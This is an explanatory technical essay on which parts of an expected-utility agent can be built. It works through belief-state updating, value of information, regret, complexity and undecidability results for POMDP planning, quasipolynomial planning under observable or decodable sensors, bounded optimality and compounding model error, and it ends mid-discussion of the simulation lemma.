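# Which Parts of an Expected-Utility Agent Can Be Built: State Estimation, Outcome Models, Search and Uncertainty

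## What an expected-utility agent has to compute

An expected-utility agent is a system that chooses the available action with the best result on average. It assigns each possible outcome of an action a probability and a utility, which measures how good the outcome would be. The action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. Daniel Bernoulli introduced the idea in a 1738 paper on measuring risk, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it an axiomatic foundation in 1944. Engineers have since used it to design machines that must act on incomplete information, such as systems that warn pilots of a coming collision.

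The rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility is short to state but hard to carry out. The agent needs a good estimate of the current state of the world and of what each action would lead to, and then it has to compare more courses of action than any computer could list. Outside small problems, nobody does this exactly. Real systems approximate each part of the calculation, so the practical question is which approximations work and where they fail.

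### The rule and the loop

Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray write the rule down in *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022). Let $o$ be what the agent has observed, $a$ an action, and $s'$ a state the action may lead to, where a state means everything about the world at one moment that matters for what happens next. Then

$$EU(a \mid o) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, o)\,U(s'), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a EU(a \mid o).$$

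Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this sum from conditions on an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent can compare any two options, its preferences never run in a circle, small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference, and mixing two options with the same third one in the same proportion never reverses their order. Then there is a utility function $U$ for which the sum above ranks all options as the agent does. Only the scale and zero point of $U$ are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

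People break these conditions. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's questionnaires, most students preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75, and then preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 to an 8% chance of losing 100. No utility function fits both answers. This makes it hard to decide where a machine's utilities should come from, but that question is separate from how the machine computes with them. What follows takes the utility function as given, except in search. A program that cannot look ahead to the end of a problem has to estimate how good the situation is where it stops, and the accuracy of that estimate limits the quality of the search.

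An agent that acts more than once repeats the same steps. It observes something and updates its probabilities for the current state, which is called state estimation. It then works out what each action would lead to using an outcome model, which is anything that predicts the next states or observations from a state and an action. It compares the actions by those predictions, which is called search or planning. Then it acts and observes again.

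The standard formal version of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate payoff. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle the probabilities for the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. The agent maximises its expected total reward over a horizon, the number of steps ahead that count. The horizon can also be infinite, with a reward $t$ steps away counting only $\gamma^t$ as much, for some $\gamma$ below 1. (One way to read $\gamma$: after every step there is a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the whole thing stops.) A policy is a rule that gives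 an action for every situation, and a value function gives the total future reward to expect from each state. Under the best policy,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

This is the expected-utility rule again, with the value of the next state doing the job of utility.

In an MDP the agent always knows the current state. The partially observable version, the POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Now the agent needs a memory, and a single best guess makes a poor one. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building that is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Keep only the likelier floor and the doubt disappears from the record, along with the reason to go and read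 a sign. So the agent keeps a belief state instead, a probability for every possible state given everything it has done and observed. After each step it updates the belief state $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum applies the outcome model to the old belief. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

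A small example from the same paper has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The other three are blank and look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each blank square, moves east, and does not see the goal. Its belief, from west to east, is now 0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.10, 0.164, 0, 0.736. Although the agent has seen only blank squares, it now assigns nearly three quarters of the probability to the east end, because a move east from the second square would very likely have reached the goal.

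A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the history that bears on the current state. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an ordinary MDP whose states are belief states, an approach that goes back to Karl Johan Åström in 1965. The best policy for that MDP, together with a correct state estimator, gives the best possible behaviour in the original problem. This result relies on the strong assumption that $T$, $O$ and $R$ are all correct.

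### One machine and its alarm

Suppose one machine in ten is faulty. Each machine has an alarm, which sounds for 90% of faulty machines and 20% of sound ones. A needless repair costs 100 and a missed fault costs 1,000. (Costs are negative utilities, so the agent now wants the lowest expected cost.)

| | Machine is faulty | Machine is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0 | 100 |
| Leave alone | 1,000 | 0 |

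Let $p$ be the probability of a fault. On average, repairing costs $100(1-p)$ and leaving the machine alone costs $1{,}000p$. The two are equal at $p = 100/1{,}100 \approx 0.091$, so the agent should repair whenever $p$ is higher.

Without an alarm, $p$ is 0.10, just over the threshold, so the best policy is to repair every machine, at an expected cost of 90 each (never repairing would cost 100). With an alarm, 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 of all machines are faulty and set it off, and 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18 are sound but set it off anyway, for a total of 0.27. The probability of a fault after an alarm is therefore 0.09/0.27, or 1/3, which is above the threshold. After silence it is 0.01/0.73, or about 0.014, which is below the threshold. The agent therefore repairs a machine only when the alarm sounds.

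Two thirds of the machines the agent repairs will turn out to be sound, but repairing them is still correct, because the best action can be the one that suits the less probable state. Elkan (2001) emphasises this in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, with the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment which is probably legitimate. Elkan also derives the probability threshold for any two-by-two table of costs, and shows that if the table is reasonable (an error always costs more than the right answer), the costs affect the choice only through this threshold.

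Elkan objects, though, that a well-known set of loan data lists a cost of 0 for rejecting a bad customer and 1 for rejecting a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. His objection seems to apply to the table above, since a repair presumably also costs 100 whether or not the machine needed it. He is right that the costs are inconsistent, and such a table gives wrong totals when someone compares two groups of customers, but it still gives the right decisions. Changing the cost of repairing a faulty machine from 0 to 100, and of not repairing it from 1,000 to 1,100, adds the same amount to both actions in that state, so the threshold stays at 0.091. The table shows how much more each action costs than the best action in the same state.

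### What the alarm is worth

With the alarm, the expected cost per machine is 0.18 × 100 for needless repairs plus 0.01 × 1,000 for missed faults, or 28. Without it, the cost was 90. The difference of 62 is the alarm's value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from observing something before choosing. It is also the most anyone should pay for one use of the alarm. A perfect test would reduce the cost to zero, so it would be worth 90.

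*Simple Decisions* gives the general formula. Write $EU^*(o)$ for the expected utility of the best action after observing $o$. Then

$$VOI(O' \mid o) = \Big(\sum_{o'} P(o' \mid o)\,EU^*(o, o')\Big) - EU^*(o).$$

This value is never negative, and it is zero whenever the observation could not change the agent's choice. For example, with the alarm's error rates unchanged, if a missed fault costs 150, the threshold for repair rises to 0.4. The agent then leaves the machine alone whether or not the alarm sounds, so the alarm is worth nothing. If a missed fault instead costs 10,000, the threshold drops to about 0.01, which is below the 0.014 probability of a fault when the alarm is silent, so the agent always repairs the machine and the alarm is again worth nothing.

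Valuing observations one at a time can also mislead an agent. In the earlier case where a missed fault costs 150, suppose the machine has a second alarm whose errors are independent of the first's. Either alarm alone is worth zero. But if both sound, the probability of a fault is 0.69, above the threshold of 0.4, and the pair saves 8.55 per machine. An agent that buys the most valuable single observation and stops when none is worth its cost would never buy either alarm, which is why *Simple Decisions* calls this procedure a heuristic. A POMDP avoids the problem in principle because it treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information alike. Moving forward may show the robot that it is in a dead end, and stopping to ask the way uses up time, so the agent weighs both effects of every action together.

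An agent does not always have probabilities to work with. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents ask people for the facts a plan depends on, measures the loss from a missing fact without them. It uses the smallest worst-case loss that any plan allows, a criterion due to Leonard Savage (1951). For the machine, that plan is to repair, which loses at most 100, so the loss from not knowing the machine's condition is 100 by this measure and 90 by expected utility. The two measures will not always be this close.

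### Regret, and where it comes from

Regret is the expected utility an action loses compared with the best available action. Suppose the alarms on three machines have sounded and, on average, one of the three is faulty. Repairing all three costs 200 and leaving them all alone costs 1,000, so leaving them alone has a regret of 800, or about 267 per machine.

The same loss can come from two quite different faults in the agent. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate them by asking a language model for a probability and, separately, for an action. Let $p^*$ be the correct probability, $\hat a$ the action the model chose, $a^{\hat p}$ the action that would be best if its stated probability were right, and $a^*$ the best action in fact. With $L(a, p^*)$ for expected cost,

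$$\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{total regret}} = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}.$$

Suppose the alarm sounds and a model puts the probability of a fault at 0.05. If it acts on that estimate, it leaves the machine alone, and the 267 is all belief loss. If it gives the correct probability of 1/3 but still leaves the machine alone, perhaps because "sound" is the more likely state, the belief loss is zero and the 267 is all residual. If it states 0.05 but repairs the machine anyway, the residual is minus 267 and the total is zero, because the model made a good choice that its stated belief does not explain. An estimate of 0.20 is also badly off, but it produces no belief loss because it lies on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. Sun and colleagues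 do not assume that the model bases its choice on the probability it states, so a residual may reflect a poor report as well as a poor decision.

One can also measure an action against the agent's own belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits the shortfall against an agent that knows the true state into two parts. For the three machines with alarms, leaving them all alone falls 1,000 short. Of this, 800 is the belief-action gap, which a better choice under the same belief would have saved. The other 200 comes from not knowing which machine is faulty, and only more information could recover it.

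### Four kinds of uncertainty

The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, sorts what an agent does not know into four kinds, including state, outcome and interaction uncertainty. State uncertainty is about how things are now, such as whether a machine is faulty or whether a parked truck hides a pedestrian. Outcome uncertainty is about what an action will bring about, such as how quickly a pilot will respond to a warning. Interaction uncertainty is about what other agents will do, such as the pilot of the other aircraft, or a factory worker who may start switching alarms off because 18 in every 27 are false.

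Model uncertainty is doubt about the numbers the agent calculates with. In the machine example, these are one base rate and two error rates. The belief state treats them as fixed, so however carefully the agent updates, its probability of 1/3 doesn't account for the possibility that they are wrong. Elkan proves how such a probability should change when only the base rate changes. If one machine in fifty is faulty instead of one in ten, an alarm means a fault with probability 0.084, and the better choice changes from repairing the machine to leaving it alone, though the expected costs are close, at 91.6 and 84.1 respectively. A designer can make the base rate an unknown part of the state and let the agent learn it, but the agent then has a larger state to track.

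### Thirty machines

Thirty machines with two states each have $2^{30}$ joint states, about a billion. If every machine fails independently and has its own alarm, thirty separate probabilities contain everything the joint belief would. If the machines share a power supply, so that one fault makes others more likely, those thirty probabilities are no longer enough. A billion probabilities fit in a laptop's memory, but a naive belief update sums over every pair of old and new states, which is about $10^{18}$ terms for a single step.

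Time is worse. With two actions and two observations, each step can go four ways, so 20 steps give $4^{20}$ possible histories, about $10^{12}$. A complete plan has to name an action for every sequence of observations that might come up. In *Exact Belief State Planning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray count the plans for a horizon of $h$ steps as

$$|A|^{(|O|^h-1)/(|O|-1)},$$

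where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. For the 20-step problem that is $2^{1{,}048{,}575}$, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

Most of these plans are useless. In the chapter's toy problem about a parent, a baby and three possible actions, there are 27 two-step plans, and 25 of them are never worth using, whatever the parent believes. An algorithm can discard those 25 before it builds longer plans. There are limits to how much work this can save, because exact belief updating and exact planning are both provably hard in general.

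### Three tests for an approximation

Since a large problem forces approximation everywhere, each part needs some standard to meet, and the machine example suggests three.

The first is accuracy, which is measured differently for each part. A state estimator should, among other things, be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about a third of the machines it gives a 1/3 probability of being faulty should prove faulty. An outcome model should predict what happens next, and a search procedure should find plans close to the best available under its model.

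The second test, measured by regret, is whether the part improves decisions. A part can pass either test and fail the other. The same alarm was worth 62 or nothing, depending on the cost of a missed fault. An estimate of 0.20 led to the same choice as the correct 1/3, but a much smaller error near the threshold would have changed the choice.

The third is whether the part keeps working as the problem grows. Growth can mean more states, as when the agent watches thirty machines instead of one, or a longer horizon. It can also mean more variety in the situations the agent meets. If an alarm system set up in a plant where a tenth of the machines are faulty is moved to one where a fiftieth are, its probabilities will be wrong from the first day, even with no more machines to watch or steps to plan.

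## Proofs about the difficulty of exact belief updating and planning

No computer could list every plan for thirty machines, but that doesn't by itself prove that planning is hard, because a clever algorithm may not need the list. People can sort a pack of cards, for example, without trying every order. Complexity theorists study how much work even the best possible algorithm must do, and how that work grows with the length of the problem's description.

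Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems, such as whether any policy earns at least 50 on average, into classes. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. NP contains those where a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory. EXP allows exponential time, and NEXP is defined like NP but allows exponential time to check the proof. A problem is hard for a class if an algorithm can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

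Each of the classes P, NP, PSPACE and EXP contains the ones before it. Most complexity theorists believe that P, NP and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved it. P and EXP are known to differ. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would therefore be very surprising, and one for an EXP-hard problem cannot exist. These results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size.

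### When the agent sees the state

An agent that always sees the state can plan backwards, working out the value of every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. With $n$ states, $n$ actions and $n$ steps, this takes about $n^4$ operations, because each combination of step, state and action needs a sum over the next states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is complete for P, so using many processors at once probably won't speed it up much, except where every action has only one possible outcome.

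However, $n$ is the number of states, and adding a machine to the factory doubles it while adding only a few numbers to the description. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) considers MDPs described compactly by listing which variables at one step influence which variables at the next. For these, even coming within a fixed distance of the best value is EXP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore do this for all such MDPs, even when the agent sees everything, and this conclusion doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. Particular cases can still be easy. For example, thirty machines that don't affect each other or compete for the same repair crew can be solved as thirty separate small problems.

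### When the state is hidden

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that finite-horizon planning is NP-complete if the agent observes nothing and PSPACE-complete in a general POMDP. Lusena and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal plan is hard too.

A logical formula might have ten clauses, each a short list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies all ten is an instance of a standard NP-complete problem. The formula can be turned into a planning problem in which one clause is picked at random and the agent doesn't know which. The agent sets the variables one after another, without observing anything, and succeeds if its settings satisfy that clause. If the formula has a solution, the agent can succeed every time. Otherwise, any settings fail at least one clause, so the agent succeeds with probability at most 0.9.

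Those two numbers are too close to rule out rough approximations, so Lusena and colleagues put 100 copies of the problem in a row and give a reward of 1 only for getting through all of them. The best expected reward is then either 1 or at most $0.9^{100}$, which is less than 0.00003. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best possible reward could be used to tell whether the formula had a solution. So no polynomial-time algorithm can give that guarantee unless P = NP, and the same is true for any other fixed percentage.

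If the agent can make observations, chance and the agent can take turns setting variables, with the agent seeing each chance result before it sets the next variable. The agent then needs a reply to every possible sequence of chance moves, which raises the problem's complexity to PSPACE. Here the gap comes from a 1992 theorem by Adi Shamir, which allows a translation in which the best probability of success is either close to 1 or close to 0.

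Nor does it help, in the worst case, to do the thinking in advance. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step, even after unlimited preparation. Restricting the agent to simple policies helps only somewhat. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with short descriptions, and there the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. For policies with no memory at all, which react only to the latest observation, Lusena and colleagues prove something odder: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one that is at least as good as the average of all of them. (Drawing a policy at random gets the average in expectation, but it guarantees nothing about the policy drawn.)

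Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that planning with an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. They started from a known result about machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between states. For these machines, it is undecidable whether some string leads to acceptance with a high enough probability. An agent that sees nothing and chooses a sequence of actions faces the same problem, with actions in place of symbols. The later journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to total rewards, with or without discounting.

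This is less of a problem when rewards are discounted. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95. Everything after step 104 then adds less than 0.1 to a total that can reach 20, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.1 can ignore those later rewards and solve a finite problem. But no algorithm can determine in every case which side of a threshold the exact best value lies on. Without discounting, later rewards keep their full weight, and even an approximation with a guaranteed error bound is uncomputable.

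### Updating the belief

If the states fit in a list of length $S$, a belief update takes about $S^2$ operations, which is little computation by the standards of this section. The difficulty again arises when the states are described compactly instead of listed. The usual compact description is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a small table of probabilities given the variables that directly influence it.

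Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. He represented each variable of a logical formula as a coin flip and added a final variable that is true when the flips satisfy the formula. The probability that this final variable is true is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation is also hard, even if the permitted error is anything less than 0.5. Suppose an algorithm could estimate, within that error, the probability that the first variable is true given that the formula holds. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability isn't zero, so some solution makes the first variable true. If the estimate is lower, some solution makes that variable false. Fixing the variable accordingly and repeating the process for the others produces a solution if there is one. Always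 answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller error unless P = NP.

The difficulty comes from conditioning on evidence. Without evidence, one can estimate an event's probability by simulating the network and counting how often the event occurs. About 18,500 runs give an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many variables there are. But an agent updating its belief state always has evidence, and can count only the runs that match it. With thirty independent machines and alarms of the kind described earlier, a particular pattern of eight alarms sounding appears in about one in 36 million simulated runs.

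### Several agents

Planning becomes harder when several agents share a goal but not their observations. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove that planning for even two such agents is NEXP-complete over horizons shorter than the number of states, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The result holds even if the two agents' combined observations would identify the state exactly, so the difficulty comes from each agent not knowing what the other has seen.

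Their proof uses a tiling puzzle on a board too large to write out, though its size can be written in a few digits. Each agent privately learns one location on the board and has to name the tile that goes there. The agents avoid a penalty only if their answers always fit together, which requires a consistent tiling of the whole board. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

### Two curses

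Joelle Pineau and colleagues named the two sources of exponential growth in POMDP planning. The curse of history is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, as in the $4^{20}$ histories of the thirty-machine example. An agent can avoid storing histories by planning over belief states, but these form a continuum, so a planner has to pick a finite grid of them. The curse of dimensionality is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and probabilities in steps of a tenth, the grid has 92,378 points. Twenty states need steps of a twentieth for about the same overall accuracy, which gives 69 billion points.

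Any general planner that guarantees a good policy faces at least one of the two curses. It can avoid both only by making assumptions about the problem.

### A sensor that is right half the time

In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) make an assumption about the sensor but none about how the world changes. They argue that a designer can often buy a better sensor but can rarely change the system's dynamics.

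Let $b$ and $b'$ be two beliefs, and $Kb$ the probabilities of the various readings that belief $b$ implies. Measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences in probability. The sensor is $\gamma$-observable if, for all pairs of beliefs,

$$\|Kb-Kb'\|_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1.$$

For example, a robot might be in a building with 100 rooms, with a sensor that reports the right room half the time and a random room the other half. The random reports are equally likely under any belief about where the robot is, so the reading probabilities implied by two beliefs differ by half as much as the beliefs themselves, and $\gamma = 1/2$. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to discounting.) According to Golowich and colleagues, nobody had a planning algorithm with a useful guarantee even for this simple sensor.

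The condition requires more than a sensor that can tell every pair of states apart. Suppose a sensor always shows 0 in one state, always shows 1 in another, and shows either with equal probability in a third. Any two of these states have different reading probabilities, but a belief split evenly between the first two implies the same probabilities as certainty about the third, so $\gamma$ is zero. Golowich and colleagues prove that telling every pair of states apart is not enough for efficient planning, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that formulas like the ten-clause one take exponential time to solve in the worst case.

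Under observability, the belief state soon stops depending on where it started. Suppose one filter (a procedure that updates the belief) starts from the correct belief and another starts from equal probabilities for all $S$ states, and both then receive the same actions and observations. After $t$ steps, leaving out a constant, the expected distance between them is at most

$$(1-\gamma^4)^t\,S.$$

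The proof tracks the distance between the two beliefs at each step. Applying the outcome model never increases it. An observation can increase it, but on average brings the beliefs closer, because they predict different readings and only one set of predictions is right. Earlier work had proved a slow rate of shrinkage, at which planning would need a memory longer than the horizon. Golowich and colleagues prove exponential shrinkage by using a different measure of distance. Either this distance varies a lot from one reading to another, so that some readings shrink it sharply, or the beliefs are far enough apart for an ordinary reading to shrink it.

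A planner can therefore forget everything except the last few actions and observations. It computes a value for each possible recent window instead of each full history, and the window only has to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. With $A$ actions, $O$ observations and $H$ steps, the planner comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value in time

$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\epsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

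for some constant $C$. Such a running time is called quasipolynomial: the exponent grows, but only as a logarithm. Golowich and colleagues also prove, again under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm can bring it down to polynomial.

### When the filter never forgets

This assumption fails for the office robot from the previous section, which is unsure which of two floors it is on, if the floors are alike throughout. A robot that starts 90% sure of one floor will still be 90% sure after a thousand steps, and one that starts at 50% will stay at 50%.

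Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, a recent preprint, cover this case too. They call a sensor $\rho$-decodable if some rule $D$ for guessing the state from the current reading alone is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is:

$$\sum_{o} K(o\mid s)\,D(s\mid o)\;\ge\;\rho \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The rule for the 100-room sensor is to believe the reading, which gives $\rho$ just over 1/2, and the rule for the two look-alike floors is to toss a coin, which gives exactly 1/2. With a dead sensor, guessing at random still gives $\rho = 1/S$, but the theorem then guarantees nothing useful.

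The proof treats each step as if a hidden coin decided whether the guess was certain to be right, with probability $\rho/2$, or came with no such assurance. Dobson and colleagues call the first kind of step a reveal. If the agent knew when the last reveal happened, it could start from the revealed state and compute its belief exactly from what came after. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each of the last $L$ steps. The belief state is then a mixture of at most $L$ simpler beliefs, each of which depends only on the recent window, and the mixing weights carry whatever still matters from further back. The planner needs a grid only for the weights, which have about $L$ dimensions instead of $S$. It suffices to take

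$$L=\min\left\{H,\ \left\lceil \tfrac{2}{\rho}\ln\tfrac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil\right\},$$

since a run of $L$ steps without a reveal is then too rare to cost much. (ChatGPT suggested the main strategy for a narrower version of the theorem, which the three mathematicians then generalised and simplified.)

Every $\gamma$-observable sensor is also decodable, with $\rho$ at least $\gamma^2/9$, so the new theorem covers the old case. It is also easier to apply, because a designer can compute the best $\rho$ for a given sensor in polynomial time, whereas computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard. But the older algorithm has a better running time when the horizon is long.

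### Why quasipolynomial can still be too slow

Suppose the 100-room robot has four actions and 100 steps, earns a reward of at most 1 per step, and needs a policy whose total reward is within 1 of the best. With $\rho = 1/2$, the formula gives $L = 43$. Dobson and colleagues' bound on the planner's table is then more than $10^{450}$ entries, while listing every history would take only about $10^{260}$. This bound becomes the smaller of the two only when the horizon passes about 200 steps, and by then both are far too large for any computer.

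The constants in Golowich and colleagues' theorem also make its bound loose. The simplified bound above gives 143 steps before the two filters in the 100-room building are within 0.01 of each other. In the detailed proof, $\gamma^4$ is divided by $2^{40}$, which raises the number to more than $10^{14}$ steps. The actual filter is much faster. If the robot stands still, two matching readings take it from complete ignorance to 99% certainty about its room.

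So the bounds are very loose, and a planner might do well with a much shorter window. But the number of possible window contents grows exponentially with the window's length. With 400 combinations of action and reading per step, a window of three steps has 64 million possible contents, and a window of five has about ten trillion.

### Does intractability rule out expected utility?

Some critics conclude from results like these that expected utility cannot describe how any real agent works. They argue that maximising it requires computations that are NP-hard or worse, which no brain or machine can do in general. The usual answer is that real agents approximate.

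Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij reject approximation as a general answer to intractability in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). They were writing about Bayesian models of the mind, but their argument also applies to planning. Approximation with a guarantee is intractable for the same unrestricted range of problems, as Dagum and Luby's theorem shows for beliefs and Lusena and colleagues' theorems show for plans. Saying that an agent approximates therefore does not resolve the difficulty unless one also says on which problems the approximation is good. They propose stating which features make problems tractable and limiting the claim to problems with those features.

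The proofs are correct, but an agent can often avoid the difficulty they describe if its problem has the right structure. Exact inference in a Bayesian network is fast if the network is close to a tree in shape. For example, if thirty machines are linked only through a shared power supply, then at any one moment an agent can do the calculation for each machine twice, once with the power supply working and once with it faulty, without enumerating the billion joint states. Observability and decodability are similar restrictions. Whether the problems an agent meets satisfy these restrictions is an empirical question.

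Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian give a different reply in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They move the optimisation from the agent's actions to its program. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average over the situations it will face, as any other program that could run on the same machine:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(\ell, M, E),$$

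where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run and $V$ is the expected utility of running $\ell$ in environment $E$. Computation time counts against a program just as a bad action does. By this standard an agent can be optimal without computing any probabilities. The rule "repair the machine when the alarm sounds" gets the best possible expected cost, and a strip of wire could implement it.

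Finding the best program may be harder than the original decision problem, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. This allows programs that fall short only by a constant factor in speed. For example, suppose an agent doesn't know its deadline but has a good program for each fixed deadline. It can run the programs for 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on in turn, keeping the answer from the latest finished run. Whenever the deadline comes, that run used more than a quarter of the time elapsed, so a machine four times as fast makes up for the lost time.

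Bounded optimality keeps expected utility as a standard for judging agents but gives much less support for using it to describe how they work internally, because the best program for a given machine may contain no belief state, outcome model or search. Whether those parts are worth building depends on the machine and the environment.

### Hard instances and typical ones

The hard problems in these proofs are encoded logic puzzles, and few engineers would design a robot to work under their conditions. In the 100-copy construction, the agent acts without observations and gets nothing unless it succeeds every time. Golowich and colleagues point out that one of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's reductions also gives the agent no observations of the hidden state. They say this led them to look for a condition on the sensor.

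A hardness proof also doesn't show how often hard cases come up. Deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is NP-complete, yet commercial chip designers routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The proof doesn't apply to any fixed problem size either, because it concerns problems that grow without limit, and a factory may never have more than thirty machines. Lusena and colleagues expect existing algorithms to be both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, and rule out only a guarantee for every POMDP. They argue that testing an approximation may be the most suitable way to find out in reasonable time how good it is.

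## Proofs about how an error in one part affects the decision

Testing can show how accurate an approximation is, but not how much accuracy the decision needs. Several theorems prove bounds on how much an error in one part can worsen the decision, but they rely on assumptions that real agents often don't meet.

### Compounding error

To look several steps ahead, an agent usually feeds each predicted state back into its outcome model to predict the next one. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout. From the second step on, the model starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, so each prediction includes the effects of earlier errors as well as a new error.

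Suppose each prediction adds a new error of at most $e$, and one step multiplies any existing difference between two states by at most $L$. The error is then at most $e$ after one step, $Le + e$ after two, and after $H$ steps

$$e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $eH$ if $L = 1$. For $e = 0.01$ this gives:

| Sensitivity $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
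| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

A better model helps much less when $L$ is above 1. At $L = 1$, reducing $e$ from 0.01 to 0.001 means the bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps instead of 100. At $L = 1.1$, the same reduction means it reaches 1 after 48 steps instead of 25.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved this bound for models that predict probabilities in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the error as the average distance the predicted probability must be moved to match the true distribution. Under total variation, another common measure, a model that misplaces a robot by a millimetre can have the same error as one that misplaces it by a kilometre. The bound is exact for some simple systems. For example, if the world multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step, and the model does the same but also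 adds 0.01, the prediction is off by 11.6 after 50 steps.

In the theorem, $L$ is the smaller of two sensitivities, the world's and the model's. A designer can limit the model's sensitivity during training but usually can't change the world's. However, a model that is less sensitive than the world may be unable to match it. If the world multiplies differences by 1.1 and the model by 0.9, the two can agree to within 0.01 only over a range of states 0.1 wide.

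The theorem also requires the one-step error to be below $e$ in every state, which nobody can check in a large problem. It covers only a fixed sequence of actions, whereas an agent that sees the new state after each action can discard the old rollout and start a new one from that state. Researchers have to measure how fast errors grow in practice.

### From wrong predictions to lost reward

An error in a predicted state doesn't always matter to the agent. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits the error in a policy's value instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for discounted rewards. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next state, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest such total. If the agent knows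 the rewards, and they lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then the value of any policy in the model differs from its real value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

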